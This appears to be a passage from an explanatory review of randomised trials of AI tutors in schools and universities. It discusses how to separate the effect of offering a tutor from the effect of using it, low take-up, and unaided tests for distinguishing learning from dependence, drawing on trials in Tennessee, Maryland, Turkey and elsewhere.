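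Clark later proposed a test of whether a different medium could deliver the same method and produce the same learning. If it could, he argued, the medium was not the cause, and a school should choose whichever was cheaper. Robert Kozma, another education researcher, replied that method and medium cannot always be separated. For example, a computer simulation can let pupils change the force on an object and immediately see its motion change, which a printed page cannot do. Kozma wanted researchers to ask what a particular medium makes possible and whether pupils learn from it.

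Much of what the Sierra Leone classes received fails Clark's test because it didn't require a device. Pairs of pupils can swap roles over a printed worksheet, and a teacher can set objectives and lead a discussion. Novelty may also have helped. Teachers described children rushing to lessons and asking to go to the computer room, and an eight-week trial can't show how much of that excitement would last for a year.

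Kozma's reply is stronger where the software responds to a pupil's own half-formed explanation. Previously only a person could do that well, and few schools can afford a person for every pupil. This is a good reason to expect AI tutors to provide something earlier software could not, but it does not establish how much pupils learn from those responses. Measuring that requires a comparison group that receives everything except the responses.

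### Changing one thing at a time

The Nigerian trial could have included such a group by having a third set of students attend the same 18 hours of sessions, in pairs and with the same teachers, but use a workbook instead of Copilot. Suppose the sessions themselves raise scores by 2 points on the invented class's scale and Copilot adds another 0.4. The trial would then show a gain of 2.4 points over students who went home, but only 0.4 over the workbook group. The first figure would be the right one for deciding whether to run the programme, and the second for deciding whether to use AI in it.

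When a tutor is part of a larger platform, researchers can isolate its effect by switching it off for half the pupils. The trial with 6,997 pupils in the Stanford review used this design, and the tutor did not improve learning overall. Small effects are less surprising when the comparison group already has much of what the product offers, as it did in this trial. The same applies to the Tennessee trial, where the comparison group also used mathematics software.

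Researchers can also give everyone the same AI and vary one feature. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, did this in a five-month Python programming course at ten high schools in Taipei. Every student had the same video lessons, practice platform and chatbot, which held back answers until the student had made a real effort. Half worked through the problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm, not the chatbot, chose the difficulty of each new problem. The language model GPT-4o had helped write the problems before the course began, and teaching assistants had checked them.

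For each student, the algorithm estimates how many serious attempts a typical problem now takes, how low that number will eventually fall, and how quickly. After each problem, a language model counts the serious attempts, ignoring resubmissions that only fix a typo or the spacing. The algorithm updates its estimates, simulates the next ten problems and picks the difficulty that best matches the student's skill. The target difficulty goes up a level when the gap between the current and eventual number of attempts has shrunk to 60% of its original size, and again at 40% and 20%. For a student who starts out needing five attempts and will eventually need two, the increases come at 3.8, 3.2 and 2.6 attempts.

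Students with the algorithm scored 0.15 SD higher on a final exam taken on paper without devices, with a margin of error from about 0.02 to 0.28 SD. Beginners gained 0.215 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 enrolled students. More than half of those left out were final-year students, for whom the algorithm had started a month late. Final-year students had also been assigned by lottery, so leaving them all out should not favour either side.

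Both groups completed about the same number of problems. Chung and colleagues found that the gain was associated with more time on the platform and more attempts, though they caution that this part of the analysis cannot prove that either caused it. The extra time does not undermine this trial the way it does the Nigerian one, because neither group received more lessons than the other. If students spent longer on their problems because the problems suited them better, the extra time is part of how the algorithm works.

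The 0.15 SD is good evidence for choosing problems this way, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot helped or harmed learning, because every student had it. The researchers also randomly varied the chatbot's instructions among three teaching styles and found no meaningful difference between them. Chung and colleagues surveyed earlier experiments on adapting the order of problems and found that most were less clean, because they changed several things at once or used a weak comparison group.

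A trial can test two features of tutoring together if it includes every combination of them. The Taipei team tried this in a 2024 pilot with 52 students. Either the algorithm chose the order of problems or the order was random, and students had either a GPT-4 tutor or human tutors. A larger version of this four-group design could measure what each feature adds and whether the algorithm works better with one kind of tutor. In the pilot, technical faults kept the algorithm from updating reliably, so the team used the results mainly to improve the system.

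Buyers do not always need a trial that isolates the effect of the AI. A ministry whose schools have no practice software or after-school teaching may be choosing between a complete programme and nothing, and a trial like Nigeria's suits that choice. The ministry can expect a similar result only if it also pays for the teachers, computers and extra hours.

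## Access is not use: what happens when students ignore the tutor

A school can give every pupil an account with an AI tutor, but some will never open it. Researchers can then report two results. The effect of the offer, also called the intention-to-treat effect, is the average difference in outcomes between everyone who got access, including those who ignored the tutor, and everyone who did not. The effect of use is the estimated difference the tutor made to the pupils who used it because of the offer.

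Comparing users with everyone else won't give the effect of use, because users may be keener or stronger to begin with. Researchers can work it out from the group averages instead:

effect of use = effect of the offer ÷ difference in take-up

The difference in take-up is the share of the offered group that uses the tutor minus the share of the comparison group that uses it anyway.

Suppose a lottery offers the tutor to half of 800 pupils, whose scores have the same spread as those of the invented class. A quarter of the offered pupils use it and gain three points each. The offered group's average rises by 0.75 points, and dividing that by 0.25, the share who used the tutor, gives the three-point gain per user.

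The formula assumes that the offer affects scores only through use. Suppose 25% of pupils use a tutor that adds three points to their scores, but setting it up takes lesson time and lowers every offered pupil's score by half a point. The group then gains only 0.25 of a point on average, and the formula gives an effect of use of one point instead of three. It counts any other effect of the offer as an effect of use, multiplied by four when take-up is 25% and by nearly seven when it is 15%.

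A district that buys licences for everyone gets the effect of offering the tutor, averaged over pupils who use it and pupils who don't. The effect of using the tutor helps the district judge whether raising take-up would be worth the effort, although pupils who need persuading may gain less than those who used it willingly.

### The Tennessee trial

Middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, give pupils who are behind in mathematics a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, usually in groups of four to eight. Oreopoulos and Low used a lottery in each of 18 schools to choose one or two of the three year groups to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. Of the 53 year groups, 28 were assigned to the programme and 25 continued their usual remedial work, which at 14 of the schools included other practice software. The assignment stayed the same for two school years.

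Because the sessions were compulsory, far more pupils used Khan Academy than usually do when a school only provides access. Pupils in the programme averaged about 30 minutes of practice on it a week, and the comparison groups did almost none.

The effect of the offer was 0.02 SD in the first year, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.084 SD in the second, with a confidence interval from almost zero to about 0.16 SD. Across both years, the effect was 0.062 SD per school year, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

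The trial's larger figure, about 0.14 SD for a full year of participation, is 0.084 SD divided by a take-up rate of 0.61. In the second year, pupils in the programme's year groups were in remedial sessions for an average of 61% of their terms. Pupils who caught up left the sessions, but the researchers kept them in the analysis. "Take-up" here means attending a remedial class that used Khan Academy, not talking to Khanmigo.

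Oreopoulos and Low point out that 0.14 SD is too high if pupils who left the sessions kept some of what they had learned, because the formula treats those pupils as unaffected by the offer.

Excluding pupils who left the sessions from the analysis would have been worse. Pupils leave when their scores improve, so an effective programme loses more of the pupils it has helped, and those who remain are the ones it has helped least. Among pupils still in the sessions, those in the programme had started 0.088 SD behind the comparison pupils, twice the gap in the full sample.

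### Why the gain cannot be credited to Khanmigo

Message records for 563 pupils in the second year show that most used the tutor little. Almost all (96%) sent it at least one message, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, when a tutor ought to be most useful.

Many of the messages had little mathematics in them:

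| What pupils sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Bare answers to Khanmigo's own questions | 39.4% |
| Clicks on suggested prompts | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal replies such as "idk", or requests for the answer | 12.6% |
| Messages unrelated to the work, such as a request for an essay on the history of pizza | 9.3% |

The bare answers are hard to interpret because a pupil who types "48" may be making no effort or may be following Khanmigo's instructions exactly.

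Pupils whom the lottery placed in the programme got the tutor, exercises that Khan Academy matched to their latest test scores, and sessions run in a more uniform way. No group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the trial cannot separate the tutor's effect from that of the practice.

Other evidence suggests that most of the gain came from the practice. The gain was about 0.007 SD for each hour on the website. An earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo, which Oreopoulos and Low cite, estimated 0.0047 SD an hour on average and 0.0086 SD in classrooms where pupils turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently. The Tennessee result falls within that range, so practice alone could explain it. However, the earlier study was not a randomised trial, and remedial pupils in Tennessee may respond differently from the pupils it covered.

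Within the programme, pupils who mastered more skills also gained more on the test. The number of chats made no difference once the researchers allowed for skills mastered. This is weaker evidence against Khanmigo than it looks, because if Khanmigo helped pupils to master skills, allowing for those skills would hide its contribution.

The formula can't settle the question either. Dividing the same gain by the number of chats gives 0.04 SD per weekly chat, which Oreopoulos and Low find hard to believe as the effect of a single conversation. Researchers could just as easily divide by hours or terms attended, and whichever measure they chose, they would be attributing the whole gain to it.

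The tutor may still have helped the pupils who did talk to it. In a smaller experiment in the same district, the researchers randomly varied whether pupils had an AI tutor and whether they had to use it after a mistake. AI help made pupils more likely to get the next question right, but its effect on a short test a week later was small and uncertain.

### Two readings of the same paper

Sal Khan, who founded and runs Khan Academy, responded to the trial in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. Khan Academy supplied data but did not design or run the study. Khan calls 0.14 SD "the number I want to anchor on" and argues that 0.06 and 0.08 understate the result.

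This is partly right. Pupils who have left a remedial class can't benefit from sessions they no longer attend, and the comparison groups often had rival software. But Khan describes 0.14 SD as the result for only the pupils who stayed for the whole second year. The researchers did not calculate it that way, and they explain at length why doing so would have biased the result. Khan also suggests that the figure might have been higher if the leavers had stayed, whereas the researchers warn that it may already be too high.

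The subtitle of the news article *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026) includes the phrase "no extra benefits from AI", and the article's summary says that access to Khanmigo did not improve results beyond Khan Academy practice alone. That conclusion would require a third group that had the website but no tutor, and the trial had none. The trial offers no good evidence that Khanmigo added anything, but it doesn't rule that out either.

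For a district with similar remedial classes, the most useful figure is the whole package's effect of 0.06 to 0.08 SD, for a licence costing about $15 per pupil per year. The trial is of little help to a district that already has Khan Academy and is deciding whether to add the tutor.

### The Maryland trial

The University of Maryland built an AI assistant that answers questions using an instructor's own course materials. Before making it available to all 40,000 students, the university asked its education researchers to test it. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) describes the autumn 2025 trial, which involved 30 instructors and 2,379 undergraduates. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, and half of the 30 were chosen by lottery to receive the assistant. All of the chosen instructors'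 students had access to it, but nobody had to use it.

Final grades were 0.37 SD lower in sections where students had access to the AI assistant than in sections of the same course without it. However, Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the assistant. About 40% of those who did had just one session.

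Dividing 0.37 by 0.15 gives a loss of roughly 2.5 SD per user, which is too large to believe. It would take a student from the middle of the class to below 99% of their classmates, in many cases after a single conversation with a chatbot. The same calculation for participation in online course activities, which fell by 0.90 SD, gives a loss of 6 SD per user, which isn't believable either.

The 15% covers all the courses in the trial, and take-up may have been higher in the sections behind the 0.37 SD estimate. But even if each user lost half a standard deviation, which is more than pupils usually gain from a human tutor, about three-quarters of the students in those sections would have had to use the assistant for its use to explain the estimate.

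So the drop in grades did not come mainly from students using the tool. Either having it in the course affected students in some other way, or some of the drop has nothing to do with the tool.

*AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) makes the most detailed case against the findings. Bartanen, an education professor, argues that with so few users the obvious expectation is no effect, and that a reader could reasonably dismiss the large negative estimates for that reason alone. Bartanen also objects to calling the assistant a tutor. By default it explained things directly, and only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students towards an answer. Of all requests, 73.8% asked for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work.

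Bartanen is right that this is not a strong test of AI tutoring, and the researchers limit their findings to the assistant "as configured and introduced in this study". But low take-up does not prove that the fall in grades was a coincidence, because an offer can change the behaviour of people who never take it up.

Liu and colleagues, as quoted by Bartanen, argue that any interpretation must take account of "the broader AI environment in the university and society". Their students could already use ChatGPT and similar tools. *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026), a newsletter article about the study, suggests that an official assistant on the course page may have made AI seem expected or permitted, and so led students to use other chatbots more freely.

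The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, a summary for staff, gives some support to the idea that access can affect students by a route other than use. It reports that the findings held even for students who had access but did not use the assistant. These students chose not to use it, so they are not a random group. But students with weaker high-school grades tended to use the assistant more, so excluding users should, if anything, have raised the average of those who remained.

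A drop as large as 0.37 SD is still hard to explain with the permission theory. If the assistant's arrival led an extra 30% of students to rely on outside chatbots, each of them would have to lose about 1.2 SD to lower the average that much. For the loss per student to be plausible, the change would have to affect most of the class.

Differences between instructors could explain part of the gap more simply. Final grades depend on how generously an instructor marks, and participation depends on how many quizzes and discussions an instructor sets. The lottery assigned instructors rather than individual students, so having 2,379 students does little to even out these differences. Suppose the grades instructors give typically differ by 0.3 SD from the average for their course. With 15 instructors in each group, chance would typically create a gap of 0.11 SD. If only ten instructors taught matching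 sections, five in each group, the typical gap would be 0.19 SD, and a gap of 0.37 SD would be unusual but not extraordinary.

Sources also differ on the size of the study. EDUCAUSE's conference listing for it, *AI, AI Everywhere, and Not a Chance to Think*, gives over 40 instructors and 3,000 students. The difference may only reflect people who signed up but withdrew before the lottery. If instructors left after it, the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

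The paper has changed since it first appeared in October 2026 as *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*. The later title refers to the effects of "access" to a tutor, which is what the lottery determined. The first abstract gave only the 0.37 SD estimate for grades. The later one adds the estimate across all courses, a loss of 0.29 SD that is statistically significant only at the looser 10% level (a gap that large would arise by chance in up to one trial in ten). The first version also suggested that a tutor may "displace" engagement with existing activities, which the later one changes to "reduce". The change is sensible because "displace" implies that students were using the tutor instead, and most of them never opened it.

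These changes describe the trial more accurately but do not make the estimate more reliable. The true effect of offering the assistant is probably smaller than 0.37 SD and may be zero. An easy check would be to compare the grades the same instructors gave in earlier terms, before any of them had the assistant. If those who later got it were already harsher markers, that would explain much of the puzzle.

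The university has held off on a wider launch. Its provost, Jennifer King Rice, who co-wrote the paper, told Palmer, "We don't have clear findings from the study". That is a better summary than the one for staff, which concludes that providing access "is not, by itself, an instructional intervention". If access lowered the grades of students who never used the assistant, it was a harmful intervention.

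### Two minutes a week

The Tennessee sessions at least got pupils onto the website, but Robinson and colleagues found much less use in their two trials of an AI reading platform, with 174 primary pupils in one district and 181 in the other. Some pupils worked alone, and others had a person beside them to encourage them and fix technical problems. Schools planned at least two 30-minute sessions a week. The company behind the platform says pupils typically begin to benefit at about 30 minutes a week.

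Pupils working alone averaged 2.2 minutes a week in the first district and 5.2 in the second. In weeks when they logged in, they spent a reasonable amount of time, about 13 minutes in one district and 26 in the other. But the average pupil logged in during only about four weeks of programmes that lasted 14 to 31 weeks.

The human helpers were after-school staff in the first district and older pupils in the second. They added about one minute a week in the first district and 4.4 minutes in the second, even though they spent half of each session on conversation and reflection. In the first district, pupils with a helper also read 71% more stories, but the increase was small in absolute terms, from 0.28 stories a week to 0.48.

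Reading scores did not improve, which is unsurprising because the helpers added only 22 minutes of reading practice over the whole programme in one district and 98 in the other. Carly Robinson, who led the research, said in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* that "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out" whether the AI works. Even with more practice, the trials could not have measured the platform's own effect on reading, only the effect of adding helpers, because both groups had the platform.

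Nobody knows why so few pupils used it. Some may have found it dull, and some teachers may have assigned other work, which could have been better for them. *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* describes one boy who looked at the reading tutor Amira, then at his mother, and never gave it a chance. The school matters too. At one school in the second district, pupils working alone averaged 18 minutes a week and those with helpers averaged 27, although only 25 pupils took part there. A buyer could learn a lot by finding out what that school did differently.

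### The 5 percent problem

Low use is an old complaint about educational software. Laurence Holt named it the "5 percent problem" in 2024, after noticing that the most impressive results for learning platforms often came from a small minority of heavy users. Barshay gives the rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use a product as its makers recommend, while the rest don't log in or sit idly through the scheduled time. Oreopoulos and Low cite research in which the median American user of Khan Academy practised for only a few hours a year. About 5% of students with access to Goblins met the common standard of half an hour of use a week.

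A company that reports results only for heavy users can make almost any tutor look good. Suppose a district uses a lottery to offer a tutor to 1,000 of 2,000 pupils. Without the tutor, both groups would average 60 points. Fifty of the pupils offered the tutor use it as recommended and gain three points each, and the rest ignore it. Those 50 are strong pupils who would have averaged 70 without it.

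| What the company could report | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users compared with the other offered pupils | +13.5 points | Mostly how strong the heavy users already were |
| Effect of use | +3 points | What the tutor did for 50 pupils |
| Effect of the offer | +0.15 of a point | What the district got, on average, for 1,000 licences |

All three figures come from the same randomised trial. The lottery makes the comparison between the full groups fair, but not a comparison between heavy users and everyone else. A buyer who reads "in a randomised trial, regular users gained 13.5 points" might not notice that the figure doesn't come from a randomised comparison.

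Even the accurate figure of three points can mislead a district about cost. At $15 a licence, the district would pay $15,000 for 1,000 licences, and if 50 pupils benefited, that would be $300 for each of them.

A company can also choose its definition of a user after seeing the results. It can look at pupils who did 20 minutes a week, or 30, or two problems, and publish whichever result looks best. Researchers can prevent this by setting the threshold before they see any scores. Even then, a strict threshold can inflate the effect of use. If only the 50 pupils above it count as users, but another 200 used the tutor a little and also learned something, the formula attributes the gains of all 250 to the 50. In Tennessee, take-up of Khanmigo was 96% if sending a single message counted as use, but far lower if use meant asking for help after getting something wrong.

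Heavy users are still worth studying, because if a tutor does nothing even for pupils who use it every day, better training and more reminders won't help. But the way to find out whether more use would help is to randomly assign some classes to extra support for using the tutor, and compare whole classes.

### When the comparison group has a chatbot too

Pupils may also be using ChatGPT at home, whether or not they have the tutor, and this is harder to see than use of the tutor itself. Random assignment still makes the groups comparable, but if pupils without the tutor are using ChatGPT, the trial no longer compares AI with no AI.

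In the invented class, the tutor raises a pupil's score by three points and an answer-giving chatbot lowers it by three. Suppose half the pupils in the comparison group use the chatbot, which lowers their group's average from 60 to 58.5. If everyone in the tutor group uses the tutor and gives up the chatbot, they average 63, and the trial shows a gain of 4.5 points. If half of them keep using the chatbot alongside the tutor, they average 61.5, and the gain is three points. The tutor is equally good in both cases, but the first gain is larger because the tutor also replaced the harmful chatbot.

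A school whose pupils already have chatbots should want the trial result that includes chatbots, because it matches the school's situation. But before applying that result, the school needs to know how common chatbots were in the trial. A trial from a place where few pupils have phones, or from a year when fewer pupils had discovered chatbots, measures the tutor's effect under different conditions. This matters more for courses like Maryland's, where students do much of the work on their own, than for the supervised sessions in Tennessee.

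Students may understate their own AI use when surveyed. Whitford (2026), in *Students Say They Don't Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do*, reports that a minority of US college students say they use AI for things like writing essays, while most say they know peers who do. Both results could be accurate, because if one student in five did this, a student who knew ten others would probably know at least one who did. But the survey can't show how many students didn't report their own use.

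Records of students' work may be more reliable. FutureEd describes how researchers used data from ALEKS, a mathematics practice program, to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graphing problems, which are much harder to hand over. Students began spending less time on the word problems in early 2023. A trial could include both types of problem in both groups' practice work. If time on the word problems fell further in one group, that would suggest that offering the tutor changed how much students relied on other chatbots. This information is missing from the argument over Maryland.

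## Tests without the tool: telling learning from dependence

Pupils who use an AI tutor often hand in better work straight away, which is easy to mistake for learning. Researchers can measure five outcomes, and each supports a different claim about the tutor.

| Outcome | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the tool | Whether pupils produce better work while they have help | Whether they have learned anything |
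| Unaided score straight afterwards | Whether they took something in | Whether they will remember it |
| Unaided score weeks or months later | Whether the learning lasted | Whether they can apply it to an unfamiliar problem |
| Unaided score on new kinds of problem (transfer) | Whether they grasped the idea behind the examples | Whether they will try when nobody makes them |
| Willingness to work without the tool | Whether they still attempt hard work by themselves | Whether they get it right |

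The measurements get harder to make towards the bottom of the table. Software automatically records pupils' scores while they use the tool, but a test three months later means finding the same pupils again. Willingness is even more difficult to measure, because pupils may try harder when they know someone is watching.

### Better practice, worse exams

The best-known evidence that a chatbot can harm learning comes from an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues describe it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. In the autumn of 2023, about fifty mathematics classes had four 90-minute sessions each, covering about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic at the board, students worked through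 practice problems, and then they took an exam with books and laptops closed. Every exam problem tested the same idea as one of the practice problems.

Only the practice period differed between classes. One group of classes had textbooks and notes. Another had laptops with GPT Base, a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4 that usually gave the answer when asked. The remaining classes had GPT Tutor, which used the same model. Its instructions included the correct solution to each problem and common student mistakes, both written by teachers, and required the model to give hints but never the full solution.

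The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the results as estimated differences from the textbook classes, after allowing for students' earlier grades. Converted to marks out of 100, they are:

| What students had during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The paper's main figures for GPT Base are a 48% improvement in practice and a 17% loss in the exam. These percentages look large partly because average marks were low. The exam loss was 5.4 marks out of 100, or about 0.2 SD, with a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.35 SD. That is still serious, because it equals more than half the average benefit of human tutoring.

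Students with GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high as the textbook group in practice, but no higher in the exam. The estimate is precise enough that an exam gain of more than about 0.08 SD is unlikely. The safeguards prevented the harm, but a school that bought this tutor to raise exam results would have seen little or no improvement.

GPT Base could have lowered exam scores in two obvious ways. It could have taught students wrong methods, since it gave the right answer only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" Or students could have copied its answers and missed the practice. If it had taught wrong methods, scores should have fallen most on the exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base tended to get wrong through faulty reasoning. Bastani and colleagues found no sign of this. They also found that GPT Base's simple arithmetic errors lowered practice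 scores about as much as its faulty reasoning did, although students should have been able to spot the arithmetic errors. These findings, and the many requests for the answer in the chat records, suggest that students were copying.

Laptop distraction is an unlikely explanation, because the GPT Tutor classes had laptops too. But the two products differed in whether they gave hints and whether they had the correct solutions, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each difference contributed.

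The students misjudged their own learning. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the others, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam. A satisfaction survey would therefore have missed the harm from GPT Base and suggested a benefit from GPT Tutor that was absent from the exam results.

Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that they had tested "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering" and that much more work is needed on long-term learning (*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, 2026). Students took each exam at the end of the session it covered. The experiment is good evidence that students learned less from an hour of practice when a chatbot did the practice for them, but it does not show that they became less able to learn without one.

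### Gains that lasted a week

An experiment with ordinary ChatGPT at Middlebury College in the United States had the opposite result. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay of about 500 words on it. They chose at random which students could use AI, and about two-thirds of those students did.

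The students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 SD) on a five-question test taken immediately afterwards without AI or other resources. About a week later, all the students took an unannounced ten-question test, and the gap was 3.9 points (0.21 SD). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. Graders also rated the essays the AI group wrote without AI in the second session 0.24 SD higher, with similar uncertainty.

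The week-later test is less precise than the immediate one but probably more trustworthy. In the first session, students in the AI group were more likely to break the test rules, for instance by looking things up. When Contractor and Reyes excluded everyone who later admitted breaking the rules, the immediate gain fell from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. In the second session, nobody reported breaking the rules, and the supervisors saw no one do it.

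The results may differ from those in Turkey because the AI replaced different activities. At Middlebury, the AI group spent as long on the task as the others but spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Reading is good preparation for questions about facts and concepts. In Turkey, the practice problems were the preparation for the exam, and students who copied the answers missed it. This explanation fits both results, but neither experiment tested it.

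Another experiment suggests that open access need not be harmful. In *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, 190researchblog summarises work by Fischer, Rau and Rilke, who randomly assigned 334 university students preparing for an economics exam to use a textbook alone or with a GPT-4 tutor. Unrestricted access to the tutor helped.

### Seven students who let ChatGPT write

Contractor and Reyes also report that the gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. They sorted students by reading their ChatGPT conversations, then compared each type of user with the whole group that had no AI.

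| How students used ChatGPT | Students | Test straight afterwards | Test a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| To explain things or comment on their work | 46 | +0.34 SD | +0.24 SD |
| To do the writing | 7 | +0.29 SD | −0.24 SD |
| Both | 20 | +0.58 SD | +0.28 SD |

Students got access to AI by lottery but chose how to use it, so the three groups may have differed from the start. Only seven students used it just for writing, and the margin of error around their score a week later runs from about one standard deviation below the students without AI to half a standard deviation above.

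Students who both had ChatGPT write for them and asked it for explanations scored at least as well as those who only asked for explanations. This doesn't fit the simple account that having ChatGPT write for students lowers their scores. The comparison can suggest what to test next, but a school should not base a rule on it.

Experiments that randomly assign learners to be steered towards one way of using AI give better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six, including the one in Turkey. In four, steering learners towards hints, explanations or note-taking raised later unaided scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. The other two found no clear improvement. Asking AI for explanations is therefore probably better for learning than asking for finished work, even though the evidence from the Middlebury students is weak.

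### What students remember after a longer gap

Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* reports the Brazilian study mentioned in the Stanford review. In it, 120 students had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in artificial intelligence. They were randomly assigned to a group that could use ChatGPT or one that could use only sources such as textbooks, course notes and ordinary web searches. On a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions after a 45-day delay, students who had used ChatGPT got 57.5% right, compared with 68.5% for the others, a gap of 0.68 SD.

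Barcaui interprets the gap of 11 percentage points as faster forgetting and illustrates it with curves that start both groups at 100% on the first day. But nobody tested the students that day, so the gap could have opened gradually over the 45 days or existed from the start because one group had learned less. Only an immediate test could have distinguished these explanations.

The ChatGPT group very plausibly learned less in the first place, because its students spent an average of 3.2 hours on the work, compared with 5.8 hours for the other group. Adjusting for study time reduced the gap between the groups from 1.1 to 0.65 points on a ten-point scale. The remaining gap does not prove that ChatGPT also made each hour less useful, because students chose how long to study.

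Other weaknesses make the size of the effect doubtful. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, although almost equal numbers were missing from each group. Each student also prepared only one topic, but the test covered all of them, so scores depended partly on what students learned in other ways, such as from classmates' presentations.

Different rules about study time could explain why the Brazilian and American results differ. Middlebury's students had a fixed session in a computer room with little else to do, while students in Barcaui's study could stop whenever they felt ready. If AI makes students feel ready and stop much sooner, they could learn more per hour and still end up knowing less. Barcaui's arrangement is closer to how students do homework.

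A much larger experiment used a one-week delay. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) studied more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Hamilton County, Tennessee, who used a mathematics practice platform called NUMI. Lotteries decided whether pupils had an AI tutor and whether they had to master a skill, by getting three questions in a row right, before moving on. According to FutureEd, pupils without the AI could see a worked example after a mistake, while the tutor responded to the pupil's own work.

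Pupils with the tutor worked more slowly, but after a mistake they were more likely to get their next attempt right. On the test a week later, the most encouraging result was a small and only marginally significant gain for pupils who had both the tutor and the mastery rule, mainly on material from the first exercise they had practised.

That last result calls for caution. Suppose researchers test a useless tutor in four separate comparisons, with and without the mastery rule and on practised and unpractised material. If they accept results that chance would produce one time in ten, at least one comparison will look promising about a third of the time. The test included unpractised material, so it checks transfer better than most, but the gains were concentrated on what pupils had practised.

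Akgun and Toker's seven-week study, *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (2026), suggests that the follow-up matters as much as the first session. Undergraduates tried problems with AI help before being taught the topic. They were then randomly assigned to one of three ways to revise: practice at intervals adapted to them, practice at fixed intervals, or AI-supported study that they directed themselves. How well their learning lasted depended on how the later practice was organised. Because everyone had the AI-assisted start, the random assignment tests the ways of revising but not whether that start was worthwhile.

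### Why a lower score is not yet dependence

One bad test result without the tool cannot establish dependence, because dependence means a lasting reduction in what a learner can do unaided. The invented example below shows what else a school would need to know.

A school uses a lottery to give half of a year group a chatbot for mathematics in the autumn. In December, the chatbot half averages 57 on an unaided test and the other half averages 60. In January, the school takes the chatbot away and teaches everyone a new topic that does not build on the autumn's work. If both halves average 60 on that topic, the chatbot users missed some material but can still learn as well as the other half. If the chatbot users average 57 again, or leave more of the hard questions blank than the other half, the chatbot has changed how they work.

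Only the second pattern is evidence of dependence, and detecting it takes at least two unaided tests, separated by a period without the tool. More tests would show whether the problem fades.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than most studies to measuring willingness. Across three experiments, AI help improved people's performance in mathematics and reading, but afterwards they persisted less and did worse on tasks without it. This is worrying, but people may give up early because losing a helpful tool is annoying. If they still gave up sooner a month later, that would be much stronger evidence of dependence.

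In *Beware of metacognitive laziness*, Fan and colleagues suggest that dependence might develop when students also leave metacognition, the planning and checking of their own thinking, to the AI. The researchers randomly assigned 117 university students to get help with an essay from ChatGPT, a human expert, or writing-analysis software, or to get no extra support. The ChatGPT group improved their essays most but did not gain significantly more knowledge than the others or transfer it better. The groups also planned and checked in different ways.

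Students who improve an essay without learning more about its subject have not necessarily been harmed. One essay also doesn't show a habit, since the researchers recorded how students worked while they had ChatGPT. "Metacognitive laziness" is a reasonable hypothesis about what might happen over a year, but the experiment was too short to test it.

In *Your brain and ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues used 32-electrode headsets to record electrical activity in the brain (an electroencephalogram, or EEG) while 54 people wrote essays over four sessions. One group could use only ChatGPT, another could search the web without AI, and the third had no help. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and the researchers described the accumulating harm as "cognitive debt".

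Weaker activity during an easier task is unsurprising and does not measure learning. The fourth session is more relevant to dependence because people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it. Only 18 people took part, about half of them from the ChatGPT group. The ChatGPT group was also writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the comparison group had already done so three times, so lack of practice could explain some of the difference.

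In *Your brain on ChatGPT*, a post on an investment blog, klementoninvesting calls the small number of participants the study's main weakness. With 18 people in each group, a comparison can reliably detect only differences of nearly one standard deviation or more, and the differences it finds are likely to be exaggerated. The experiment is too small to support claims that ChatGPT damages the brain.

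For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, published in 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group had not been significantly faster either. Contractor and Reyes note that programmers who asked the assistant to explain its code did better than those who delegated the work or repeatedly asked it to fix errors. As at Middlebury, the programmers had chosen these approaches themselves.

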